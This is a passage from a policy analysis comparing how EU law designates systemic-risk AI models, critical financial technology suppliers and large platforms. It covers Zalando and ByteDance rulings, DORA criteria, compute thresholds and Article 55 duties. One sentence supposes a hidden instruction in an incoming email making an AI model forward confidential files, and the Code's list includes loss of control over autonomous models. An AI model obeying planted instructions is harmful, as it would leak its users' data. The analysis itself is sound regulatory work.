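Use through other companies' products may not count toward the threshold of 45 million EU users. OpenAI describes its figure as covering "our online search features", and neither that description nor the Commission's announcement mentions API use. If 20 companies each built the same OpenAI model into a search app with 5 million EU users, the model could reach up to 100 million people, but no single app would come near the threshold. However, according to Agence Europe, the Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Digital Services Act when built into a service that is already designated. A model inside Bing could therefore come under Bing's duties.

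The Commission could cite OpenAI's count as evidence of reach under the AI Act, but the count is a poor substitute for the number of people using a particular model. It does not show which model each person used, it leaves out people who chat without searching, and it measures active rather than registered users. OpenAI also states that nobody should rely on the figure for other purposes. This statement does not bind the Commission, but OpenAI would quote it in a dispute.

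A further designation could follow under the Digital Markets Act, which covers search engines but not generative AI as such. Vermeulen and Lemoine think naming OpenAI a gatekeeper "no longer looks far-fetched", though the company would have to meet that law's stricter tests.

### Zalando: 83 million users or 30 million?

The first major court ruling on a user count under the Digital Services Act concerned Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Legally, only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an online platform, because it is the only part of the shop that hosts information from others.

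When the Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, it counted more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the value of sales in its Partner Programme. The General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

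Zalando's case depended largely on who counts as a user of a platform. The Digital Services Act counts everyone exposed to partner sellers' information, including people who only see a product's name or photograph. Sales are a bad measure of that, because ten people can look at a partner's coat before one of them buys it. Exposure was hard to measure on Zalando's website because, where Zalando and a partner sold the same product, both offers shared one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size.

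Zalando could not separate the people who had seen partners' information from those who had not, so the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as exposed to it. The court did not find that all of them had been, and the true number may have been much lower.

The court also rejected the argument that the rules were too uncertain to be lawful. In a statement to Euronews (2025), Zalando complained that the lack of a common counting method leads to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025 (case C-724/25 P), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*, expected the company to contest the definition of a user and the burden of proof. The appeal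 appears to be undecided.

Other companies are also contesting their user counts. MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (June 2026) described Google's lawsuit over its Shopping service as one of several about the 45-million-user threshold.

### ByteDance: accepting the numbers but not the conclusion

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission that it met the thresholds of the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that companies of that size are gatekeepers. It tried to rebut the presumption without disputing its numbers, but the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023, and the General Court dismissed its challenge on 17 July 2024.

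The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) describes ByteDance's argument that its impact on the EU market was small because its turnover there was low and most of its market value came from China. The court answered that ByteDance's global value and its many EU users reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users.

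ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers, because it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram and many of its users were on those networks too. The court responded that TikTok had quickly grown to half their size and that young people spent a lot of time on it. It answered the claim that TikTok was only a challenger by noting that TikTok had kept growing even after Meta and Google launched imitations.

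Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* explains that companies can rebut the presumption using arguments with or without figures, but the arguments must relate directly to the thresholds. The Commission was therefore right to disregard ByteDance's points about the law's general aims. Companies must also substantiate their arguments well enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a demanding standard. The court found that the Commission had made some mistakes, but they did not affect the result.

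ByteDance appealed in September 2024. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that the court dismiss the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, he wrote that people's use of other networks "does not, in itself, show" that TikTok is not an important gateway. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases. No judgment appeared to be public by early December 2026.

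### Contesting a count under Annex XIII

Both rulings suggest how a dispute over Annex XIII might go, though neither binds a court interpreting the AI Act. Suppose a provider offers three models to 18,000 EU business accounts, and its logs show that 7,000 of them have used the model the Commission wants to designate. If the Annex counts actual use, the model would fall below the 10,000 threshold. If the provider had no separate logs for each model, the Commission could apply the reasoning in Zalando and count all 18,000.

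The provider could answer that the Digital Services Act defines an active user and requires companies to calculate their own totals, while Annex XIII does neither. The Commission would then have to prove the count before it could use the presumption. For the same reason, a complaint about legal uncertainty would be stronger than Zalando's, although a vague number might worry a court less because it does not decide the designation by itself.

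If the provider accepted the count, it would have to dispute the presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. Evidence that most customers had sent only a few test requests would be relevant. Judging by ByteDance's case, low revenue or customers' use of rival models would probably not be enough on its own. But the AI Act does not include the word "manifestly", so the provider could argue for a lower standard of proof.

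Under the Digital Services Act, a search engine's designation would lose its basis if the Commission counted 46 million users and the correct figure was 44 million. A similar error might not overturn a model's designation under the AI Act. If the Commission counted 12,000 business users and the correct figure was 9,500, it would lose only the presumption. It could still defend the decision with the other criteria, and a court might treat the mistake as harmless.

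A lawsuit would not normally suspend the duties either. ByteDance asked for a suspension and the General Court refused. The court ruled quickly in ByteDance's case, eight months after the company sued, but Zalando waited more than two years from its designation for a ruling. A provider might have replaced the model by the time the court ruled. The provider could also request a reassessment, but a corrected count of the same customers might not qualify as a new reason.

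## How EU financial law designates critical technology suppliers

EU financial supervisors designate critical technology suppliers by considering which institutions depend on a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. By contrast, the Digital Services Act counts users without regard to who they are, and Röttger and colleagues left power grids, hospitals and banks out of their proposal for counting AI users.

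Their power comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers 20 categories of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding services. Many of these firms rent computing and software from the same few companies, so one failure can disrupt many firms at once. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* describes a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 that affected several European firms for hours and a Microsoft outage in November that lasted a day.

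The three European Supervisory Authorities make the designations jointly. They are the European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and pensions and for securities markets. DORA calls a designated company a "critical ICT third-party service provider" (ICT is information and communication technology), shortened here to "critical supplier".

### The four criteria

Article 31(2) of DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the authorities to base a designation on all of these criteria:

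- (a) how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the value of their assets;
- (b) how important those firms are to the financial system, including how many are systemically important banks and how closely other firms depend on them;
- (c) how far firms rely on the supplier for "critical or important functions", whether directly or through a subcontractor;
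- (d) how hard the supplier is to replace, because it has few competitors or because moving data and work elsewhere would be costly, slow or risky.

A function is critical or important if its disruption would seriously damage a firm's finances, services or compliance with the conditions of its licence. Processing payments would normally qualify for a bank, but booking meeting rooms would not.

When a supplier belongs to a corporate group, the authorities assess the services of the whole group, so a company cannot stay below a threshold by dividing its customers among subsidiaries. DORA excludes some suppliers, such as those that serve only their own group and those that work in a single member state for financial firms active only there.

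### The numerical tests

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out a two-step procedure for applying the criteria. In the first step, the authorities apply numerical tests to every supplier, counting only services that support critical or important functions.

| Subject of the test | What a supplier needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Share of the market | Its customers include at least 10% of the firms in one category and hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
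| Important banks | It serves one global systemically important bank, or three other systemically important banks, or one of those others with an importance score above 3,000 |
| Other important firms | It serves one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three systemic firms of other kinds |
| Difficulty of replacement | At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it "highly difficult" to move to one |

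A supplier must pass all the first-step tests. As the regulation is worded, its customers must therefore include both an important bank and an important firm that is not a bank, so a supplier that sold only to banks would fail.

Criterion (c) has no separate test. The Commission reasoned that the other tests already take it into account, because they cover only services that support critical or important functions. If 800 banks use a supplier's software and 90 of them use it for such functions, only those 90 count in the tests.

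In the second step, the authorities use their judgement to assess each supplier that has passed the numerical tests. They consider how badly an interruption would affect the supplier's customers, whether the service is critical to those customers' work, and how much the important institutions among them depend on one another. They also consider whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers.

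Under DORA, a supplier must meet numerical thresholds to be designated, but meeting them is not sufficient. Under the Digital Services Act, meeting the threshold is sufficient once the Commission has classified the service. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, meeting a numerical threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for designation.

### Twelve large banks or 12,000 small firms

Suppose one supplier runs payment software for 12 of the EU's largest banks, which together hold 40% of EU bank assets. Another sells accounting software to 12,000 small financial firms, none of which is systemically important. All the customers of both suppliers use the software for critical functions and would find it very hard to switch.

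The second supplier would serve nearly two-thirds of the firms under DORA. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* gives 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm, which implies about 18,800 firms in total. If the supplier's customers were business users of an AI model, there would be enough of them to meet the presumption in Annex XIII(f), while 12 banks would fall far short.

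DORA does not reverse that result, because neither supplier passes the first step. The supplier with 12,000 customers very probably reaches a tenth of the firms and assets in at least one category, since some categories consist mostly of small firms, but it fails because it serves no important institution.

The supplier with 12 banks fails the market-share test, which requires a tenth of the firms as well as a tenth of the assets. If the EU has 5,000 banks, which is close to the real number, 12 banks are 0.24% of the category, and the supplier would need 500. It also fails the replacement test, which counts firms regardless of their size.

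A few more customers could change the result. Suppose the first supplier also serves three clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades and cover the loss if one side defaults. If there are 15 in the EU, the supplier now serves 20% of that category.

| First-step test | 12 large banks | 12,000 small firms | 12 large banks and 3 clearing houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of firms and assets in one category | No: 0.24% of banks, with 40% of assets | Yes | Yes: 20% of clearing houses, with, say, 25% of assets |
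| Important banks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other important firms | No | No | Yes, if one clearing house is systemic |
| Hard to replace for 10% of a category | No: 0.24% of banks | Yes | Yes: 20% of clearing houses |
| Goes to the second step | No | No | Yes |

A supplier with 15 customers can therefore become a candidate for designation while one with 12,000 cannot. But DORA still relies partly on customer counts, so it leaves out a company whose failure could stop payments at 12 banks with 40% of the sector's assets. Those banks would have to manage the risk themselves, because DORA requires financial firms to prepare and test plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function.

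### Registers that the customers keep

The authorities can calculate these shares because financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. Under Article 28(3) of DORA, each firm must record every contract for ICT services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report on new contracts at least once a year, and its supervisor can demand the full register at any time. For the first designations, supervisors collected the registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. The delegated regulation requires the authorities to use this information and lets them add other data they hold.

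Customers are better placed than their suppliers to report how much they depend on a service. A cloud company knows how many banks rent its servers, but it may not know whether a bank uses them for payments or staff training. The user counts that Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models would not measure the consequences of a failure.

The AI Act has no evident counterpart to the registers. It does not require businesses to give a regulator a list of the general-purpose models they rely on and the work each model supports. The AI Office would have to compile that information from scattered contracts, surveys and requests to individual companies.

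Even the DORA registers would miss some AI use. Springlex's *Article 1 Information to be provided by ICT third-party service provider*, an unofficial copy of one of DORA's implementing rules, includes the definition of ICT services: "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. A bank that pays for access to a model over the internet buys such a service, but one that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may have no supplier to record. If a loan officer drafts credit assessments with a personal chatbot account, the bank may have no contract to put in its register.

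### The first 19 critical suppliers

The European Supervisory Authorities announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. They had collected the registers, assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors, and notified those they considered critical (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). DORA gives a supplier six weeks from that notice to submit a reasoned statement. Oversight must begin within a month of designation, and the supplier must tell its financial customers about it.

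The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies in alphabetical order and does not specify which of their services are critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's blog post, describes them as cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology providers. A rough grouping, since several companies sell more than one kind of service, looks like this:

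| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |
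| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

The two data-centre companies, Equinix and InterXion, are the clearest examples of suppliers that a count of end-users would miss. Hardly any member of the public has an account with either, but other companies' computers run in their buildings.

For each critical supplier, DORA makes one of the three authorities "Lead Overseer", choosing the one responsible for the customers with the most assets. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Banking Authority took on this role for all 19 suppliers. Overseeing them requires a large staff. According to Banco de España, more than 50 authorities from 27 countries take part, and it has itself contributed two full-time specialists.

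PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* explains that designation lets the authorities inspect a supplier, make recommendations and require it to fix problems. If serious problems persist, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This is a strong threat, but carrying it out could cause the kind of disruption DORA is meant to prevent, because the supplier is by definition hard to replace.

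It is too early to know how well the regime works. The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, but no second list seemed to be public by early December 2026. In July 2026, PwC Legal reported that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any critical supplier. The two autumn outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft happened after both companies had been designated as critical suppliers, but they are weak evidence against the regime because nobody knows how many outages there would have been without it.

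### Whether any AI developer is on the list

No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Reuters confirmed on 2 December 2026 that the list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. It does include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which develop general-purpose models, but they are also major suppliers of cloud or other IT services, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the authorities chose them because of their models.

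The regime already covers some AI use indirectly. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, it contracts with Amazon, which is a critical supplier. The authorities can examine how Amazon manages the service, including its dependence on Anthropic, but this does not give them direct oversight of Anthropic.

Anthropic or OpenAI could still become a critical supplier because of customers it reaches through cloud companies. The delegated regulation applies the same assessment to subcontractors, and criterion (c) includes indirect reliance. DORA can therefore handle the cloud-resale problem that arises under Annex XIII, but only if banks know, and can report, which developer's model the service they buy uses.

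Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list of critical suppliers "sooner rather than later". Neither official published figures on how many financial firms use AI models for critical functions.

Andries also said that AI companies were interested in joining the regime. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on oversight, a supplier can apply to become a critical supplier without waiting for the authorities to act. The application must identify its financial customers and what type of firm each one is. An AI developer might want this status to reassure banks, although the authorities would presumably apply the same criteria to suppliers that apply voluntarily.

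For now, supervisors are dealing with frontier AI mainly through financial firms. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), issued on 31 July, sets out measures that financial firms can take against the technology risks these models create. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers, but that their customers are expected to ask more of them in contracts. In their press notice, the European Supervisory Authorities (2026) say the statement also covers their plans to examine how critical suppliers handle these risks.

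### One sector, and suppliers instead of models

DORA's method depends on features of finance that many other sectors lack. Financial firms need a licence or registration, so supervisors know roughly how many clearing houses or insurers there are and can calculate 10% of a category. Before DORA, supervisors had also ranked banks by their importance to the financial system. A regulator applying the same method to every sector that uses AI would first have to define the categories, count the members of each and identify the important ones.

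The regime also designates companies, and its criteria would not tell authorities which of a company's models a bank depends on. Suppose 600 banks use one developer's models for critical functions, 300 of them an old model and 300 a new one. The authorities would count 600 customers for the developer, whereas the AI Act would require a separate decision on each model. One advantage of designating the company is that its duties continue when it replaces a model, as the duties for ChatGPT do under the Digital Services Act.

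DORA is also mainly concerned with services that stop working or become insecure. A model could wrongly reject one in 50 loan applicants for a year without causing an outage or security breach. Criterion (a) mentions the "quality" of financial services, but only as something that a large-scale operational failure might affect, and a supplier could argue that a model which runs as designed has not failed.

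DORA's supervisors had authority over financial firms before they began to oversee the firms' technology suppliers. They can require a bank to keep and correct a register of its supplier contracts and, as a last resort, to stop using a supplier. The AI Office has no comparable authority over the hospitals and power companies that use general-purpose models.

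## What training compute, user counts and place of use each catch

The AI Act relies mainly on training compute, the Digital Services Act on user numbers, and DORA on dependence. Applying all three measures to the same models makes the differences easier to see. The four models below and their figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
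| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Main use | Security and drug research | Drafting emails | Balancing power and water supply | Checking prescriptions |
| Business accounts with the developer | 200 vetted customers | 40,000 | 12 operators | 1 software firm |
| Direct users in the EU | 10,000 | 600,000 | 360 | 1 |
| People who rely on an essential service that uses the model | None | None | 20 million | 60 million patients of 9,000 hospitals |
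| Time needed to replace the model | 1 month | 1 day | 9 months | 1 year |

All four models generate text and exceed 10^23 FLOP, so they would count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. Each faces four tests:

- **Compute threshold:** the model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **Business-user presumption:** at least 10,000 EU businesses have an account with the developer that gives them access to the model.
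- **Direct-user trigger:** at least 5 million people in the EU use the model directly each month. Röttger and colleagues suggest a number in the millions, and 5 million is an invented choice.
- **Dependence test:** operators of an essential service rely on the model, directly or through a supplier, for work that would endanger the service if it failed. The service has at least 10 million users, and replacing the model would take more than three months. The criteria resemble DORA's, but the numbers are invented.

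| | Compute threshold | Business-user presumption | Direct-user trigger | Dependence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes, 30 times over | No: 200 | No: 10,000 | No |
| Model B | No: 40% of the threshold | Yes, four times over | No: 600,000 | No |
| Model C | No: 20% | No: 12 | No: 360 | Yes |
| Model D | No: 20% | No: 1, or 9,001 with the hospitals | No: 1, or about 900,000 with the doctors | Yes |

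Model A enters the systemic-risk class automatically. It has only 200 customers, so it looks minor on both user counts, but a customer could misuse it, or a thief could copy it before release.

Model B meets the presumption, though the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate it. If the model stopped working, people would write their own emails, so the greater danger is probably a shared security weakness. If a hidden instruction in an incoming email could make the model forward confidential files, the same instruction might work at 40,000 firms. Model B would also pass the direct-user trigger if an average of 125 staff at each customer used it, instead of 15.

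Model C has too few users to matter on either count. But a faulty update could cause it to give all 12 operators the same bad advice during a heatwave, when demand for power and water is high. The amount of harm would depend on whether control-room staff checked the advice, so a regulator would need to look at how the operators work as well as whom they serve.

Model D runs in the background and doctors never address it, so the developer sees only one customer. Counting all 9,000 hospitals as business users still leaves it short of the 10,000 threshold. If each hospital checks 300 prescriptions a day, the model handles 2.7 million. A fault that missed one dangerous drug combination per 100,000 prescriptions would miss 27 a day across the EU, but no single hospital would see enough cases to notice a pattern.

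None of the four meets the direct-user trigger, which is designed for consumer products such as the earlier phone model with 30 million users. In reality the tests would overlap more than they do here, because capable models tend to attract many users. The leading chatbots would probably pass the first three tests.

The result for model C depends heavily on where the threshold is set. DORA's test is met when a supplier serves a tenth of the firms in a category and those firms hold a tenth of the category's assets. Model C would fail a similar test set at a tenth of the public, because the 20 million people who rely on it are about 4% of the EU's population. If the EU had 15,000 hospitals, model D would easily pass a test set at a tenth of hospitals.

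### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an early defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a regulator needs an inexpensive way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that training compute is the best measure available for this. Compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer that uses less of it to avoid the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

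Training compute can also be known earlier than user numbers, which become available only after release. Model A's provider would know before training began that the model would cross the compute threshold, and could protect it against theft from the start.

Training costs rise with compute, so a compute threshold also leaves out most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using optimistic 2024 rental prices. By that estimate, model A would cost $210 million and models C and D $1.4 million each. Tests that catch models C and D would therefore cover developers with far smaller budgets.

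Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models to examine, and evaluations to decide which safety measures a company must take. They call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk by a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater capability, and greater capability often means more risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else linked compute to risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

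Heim and Koessler compare compute with other measures in what they describe as a first-pass ranking. They rate the number of users as closely related to some risks, such as accidents, and weakly related to others, such as a thief misusing an unreleased model. They give the same mixed rating to the applications in which people use a model. They consider user numbers easy to measure, which seems optimistic for a model that reaches most people through other companies' products. They see a combination of compute and user numbers as a promising way to catch the most widely used models.

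*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's study, reaches similar conclusions about the EU Act, but it is not independent support because Heim co-wrote it. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

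The number of models above the threshold has grown. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing it, and estimated that a handful of others had crossed it too. By April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not change the results for the four invented models, but a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be classified automatically, however many people used it.

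Erben and colleagues are not worried about dangerous models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate them under Article 51(1)(b). Their case for a higher threshold therefore depends on a power the Commission had not publicly used by early December 2026.

### What compute does not measure

Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability since Heim and Koessler wrote. They recommended counting only the first large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for R1 on later training to improve the model's reasoning. Models can also perform better by using more compute to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute.

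According to Erben and colleagues, estimates of training compute based on hardware can differ by a factor of two from those based on a model's design. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could therefore get 1.6 × 10^25 by the other, which is above the threshold.

A perfect measure of capability would still leave out how people use a model. Models C and D have the same training compute as the phone model with 30 million users, but a failure would have very different effects in each case. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and contrasts them with the Act's original approach, which regulated AI systems by their context of use.

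A more capable model can cause either more harm or less. Heim and Koessler point out that it may make fewer mistakes, but that people will also rely on it more, and they know of no data showing which effect is larger. If a new model makes half as many errors per decision but operators use it for three times as many decisions, the number of errors rises by 50%.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a model can score below the frontier on capability tests and still be risky because of its harmful tendencies, where companies deploy it or how many people use it. It proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that either pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. Under that rule, models C and D would get these tests without having to match a frontier model, provided their developers had intended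 the models for high-risk fields.

### What a designated provider must do

Designating a model is worthwhile only if the resulting duties reduce the harm. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from its use; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model and its hardware secure.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as one way for companies to show they comply with the Act.

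Before each major decision, such as releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code identifies possible systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that it must estimate how likely and severe each risk is. The company must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Specific people inside the company must be responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking the risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

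The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess. Vanschoren lists them from the third draft, and the final version kept them:

- **cyber offence**, or helping attackers carry out large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, or making such attacks or accidents easier to bring about;
- **harmful manipulation**, or enabling the targeted distortion of people's behaviour on a large scale;
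- **loss of control**, or people becoming unable to oversee and control an autonomous model.

This list leaves out everyday bias and the failure of essential services, but a provider must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that the types of risk to consider include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. A provider has more discretion over these risks, because it decides whether they are systemic for its own model.

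The Code's appendix on the sources of systemic risk lists the numbers of business users and end-users. A provider considers these numbers once its model is in the systemic-risk class, and the Code sets no threshold for them. The appendix also mentions a model's access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure. A provider that followed the Code would therefore have to consider a use like model C's, but only after its model had entered the class on some other ground.

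### How well the duties fit each kind of harm

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines whether these duties would help with harms from wide use. Based on the third draft of the Code, it concludes that most of the duties are general enough to apply, although red-teaming and protecting a model from theft mainly address frontier capabilities. It does not examine the same question for critical infrastructure, where the duties fit less well.

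| Article 55 duty | Widespread bias | Failure in critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Good fit: the provider can run the same questions many times and compare answers | Partial fit: the provider can test the model but not the control room |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Good fit: one correction reaches most users | Partial fit: the provider must first learn where the model runs |
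| Report serious incidents | Poor fit: there is rarely a single incident | Good fit for severe failures |
| Protect the model | Poor fit, except against tampering | Partial fit: helps against sabotage, not ordinary errors |

The first two duties suit widespread bias because it shows up as a pattern across many answers. If a model recommends nursing to 60% of girls and 20% of boys who describe the same interests, a provider can find that gap with a few thousand test questions, and retraining can reduce it for everyone. The evaluation might miss a bias that another company introduces. The slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in X's feature came from an instruction that X had written, so testing the underlying model alone would not have revealed it.

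Incident reporting suits sudden and visible failures. The Act counts a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, and under the Code, providers should submit a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved. But a blackout that engineers repair overnight may not be irreversible. It would then count only if it also caused, for example, a death or serious property damage. The 27 missed drug interactions a day would be even harder to report, because someone would first have to connect them to the model.

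Protecting a model against theft would do little about biased career advice or a wrong prescription. Someone who stole model C would get a second-rate text generator that others could train for a couple of million dollars. Cybersecurity would help more against an attacker who wanted to alter the copy the 12 operators were using.

Article 55 does not clearly require a provider to keep a model available, warn customers before replacing it or help them prepare a substitute. For models C and D, those may be the most useful protections. If an operator needs nine months to replace its model and the provider withdraws it with three months' notice, the operator could be without one for six months, even if the provider had met every Article 55 duty. DORA partly addresses this by requiring banks to plan and test their exit from a supplier. A similar duty for power companies and hospitals would have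 to apply to them directly.

Designation would therefore be most useful for model A, whose dangers match the risks named in the Code. It would improve testing and reporting for models C and D, but they would still lack a continuity plan. Their providers could also contest the designation by relying on the narrow reading of Article 3(65).

### Can a provider know where its model runs?

A provider cannot assess risks in a power station if it doesn't know the power station uses its model, and finding out is harder for some models than others. Model C's developer has 12 contracts and can ask each operator what it does with the model. Model D's developer deals only with a software firm, but that firm knows which hospitals it supplies. A regulator could therefore require customers to declare critical uses and each supplier to pass the information along, much as DORA's registers cover subcontractors.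 The written agreements that Article 25 requires for high-risk systems could include some of this information.

Existing documentation would help less, because a developer can describe only the uses it knows about, and a model intended for office work may end up in a control room. Under the Code's transparency chapter, providers record a model's use cases and make the document available to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This also applies to models without systemic risk, except free open-source ones.

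The objection largely holds for open-weight models. If a water company runs one on its own computers, only the company could report the use or stop it.

### Do the high-risk rules already cover this?

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. From 2 December 2027, providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Heim and Koessler argue that rules for particular applications are the right way to handle many risks that come from context, so designating the underlying model could look like regulating the same danger twice.

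This objection is strong for models C and D. The software in the 9,000 hospitals is probably a medical device, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which checks prescriptions for drug interactions can be one. If so, it must already meet medical-device rules, and will probably have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2028. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, also requires power and water companies to manage supplier risks and plan how to keep operating during disruptions.

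But the high-risk rules have gaps. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". An alarm that detects dangerous water pressure would qualify. A model that decides how to route electricity might not, because it helps run the grid rather than protect it.

The rules also apply to one system at a time. Suppose 12 suppliers each build a control-room product on model C, and each product passes its own assessment but still has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all 12 fail in the same year is practically zero if the failures are independent, but it could be close to 1% if they all come from a fault in the shared model. No supplier has to count the others that depend on the same model, and none can retrain it.

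A regulator could fill that gap without designating the model. NIS 2 allows EU bodies to carry out coordinated risk assessments of critical technology supply chains, which could show how many operators share a model. Such an assessment might be quicker than a contested designation, but it would place no duties on the model's developer.

### Would a wider net weaken oversight of frontier models?

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the duties could lose their focus if they applied to many more models. Erben and colleagues want a higher threshold partly because regulators can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models.

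How thinly the AI Office's evaluators would be spread depends on which test is used to designate more models. Suppose the office has 60 evaluators and 15 frontier models, or four evaluators for each model. Adding 45 models through a user-based test would leave one evaluator for each, while adding five through a test of whether essential services depend on a model would leave three. The business-user presumption could easily add dozens of models if access alone is enough to meet it. Nobody has published a count of the models that essential services depend on, so five may be far too low.

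According to the law firm BCLP, the Code takes a tiered approach, with measures that depend on the nature of the risks a company finds. Model C's provider could therefore concentrate on reliability and incident reporting and do little about biological weapons, since the model is too weak to help much with them. This would also reduce its costs, as a developer that spent $1.4 million on computing could struggle to pay for the same tests as model A's provider.

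Expertise is harder to divide. The AI Office would need people who understand electricity grids and hospital pharmacies as well as cyberattacks. National energy and health authorities already employ such people and know which operators matter most, so they could do much of the assessment. More than 50 authorities take part in DORA, which suggests that coordinating them would take time and money.

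### How companies could avoid each test

User counts are easy to manipulate where the rules are vague. A provider with 12,000 business accounts could move 3,000 to a reseller and report 9,000. It could also split its customers between two nearly identical models, unless the Commission treated them as one. Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as hard to circumvent, but this is less true when a company can rearrange its accounts instead of giving up customers.

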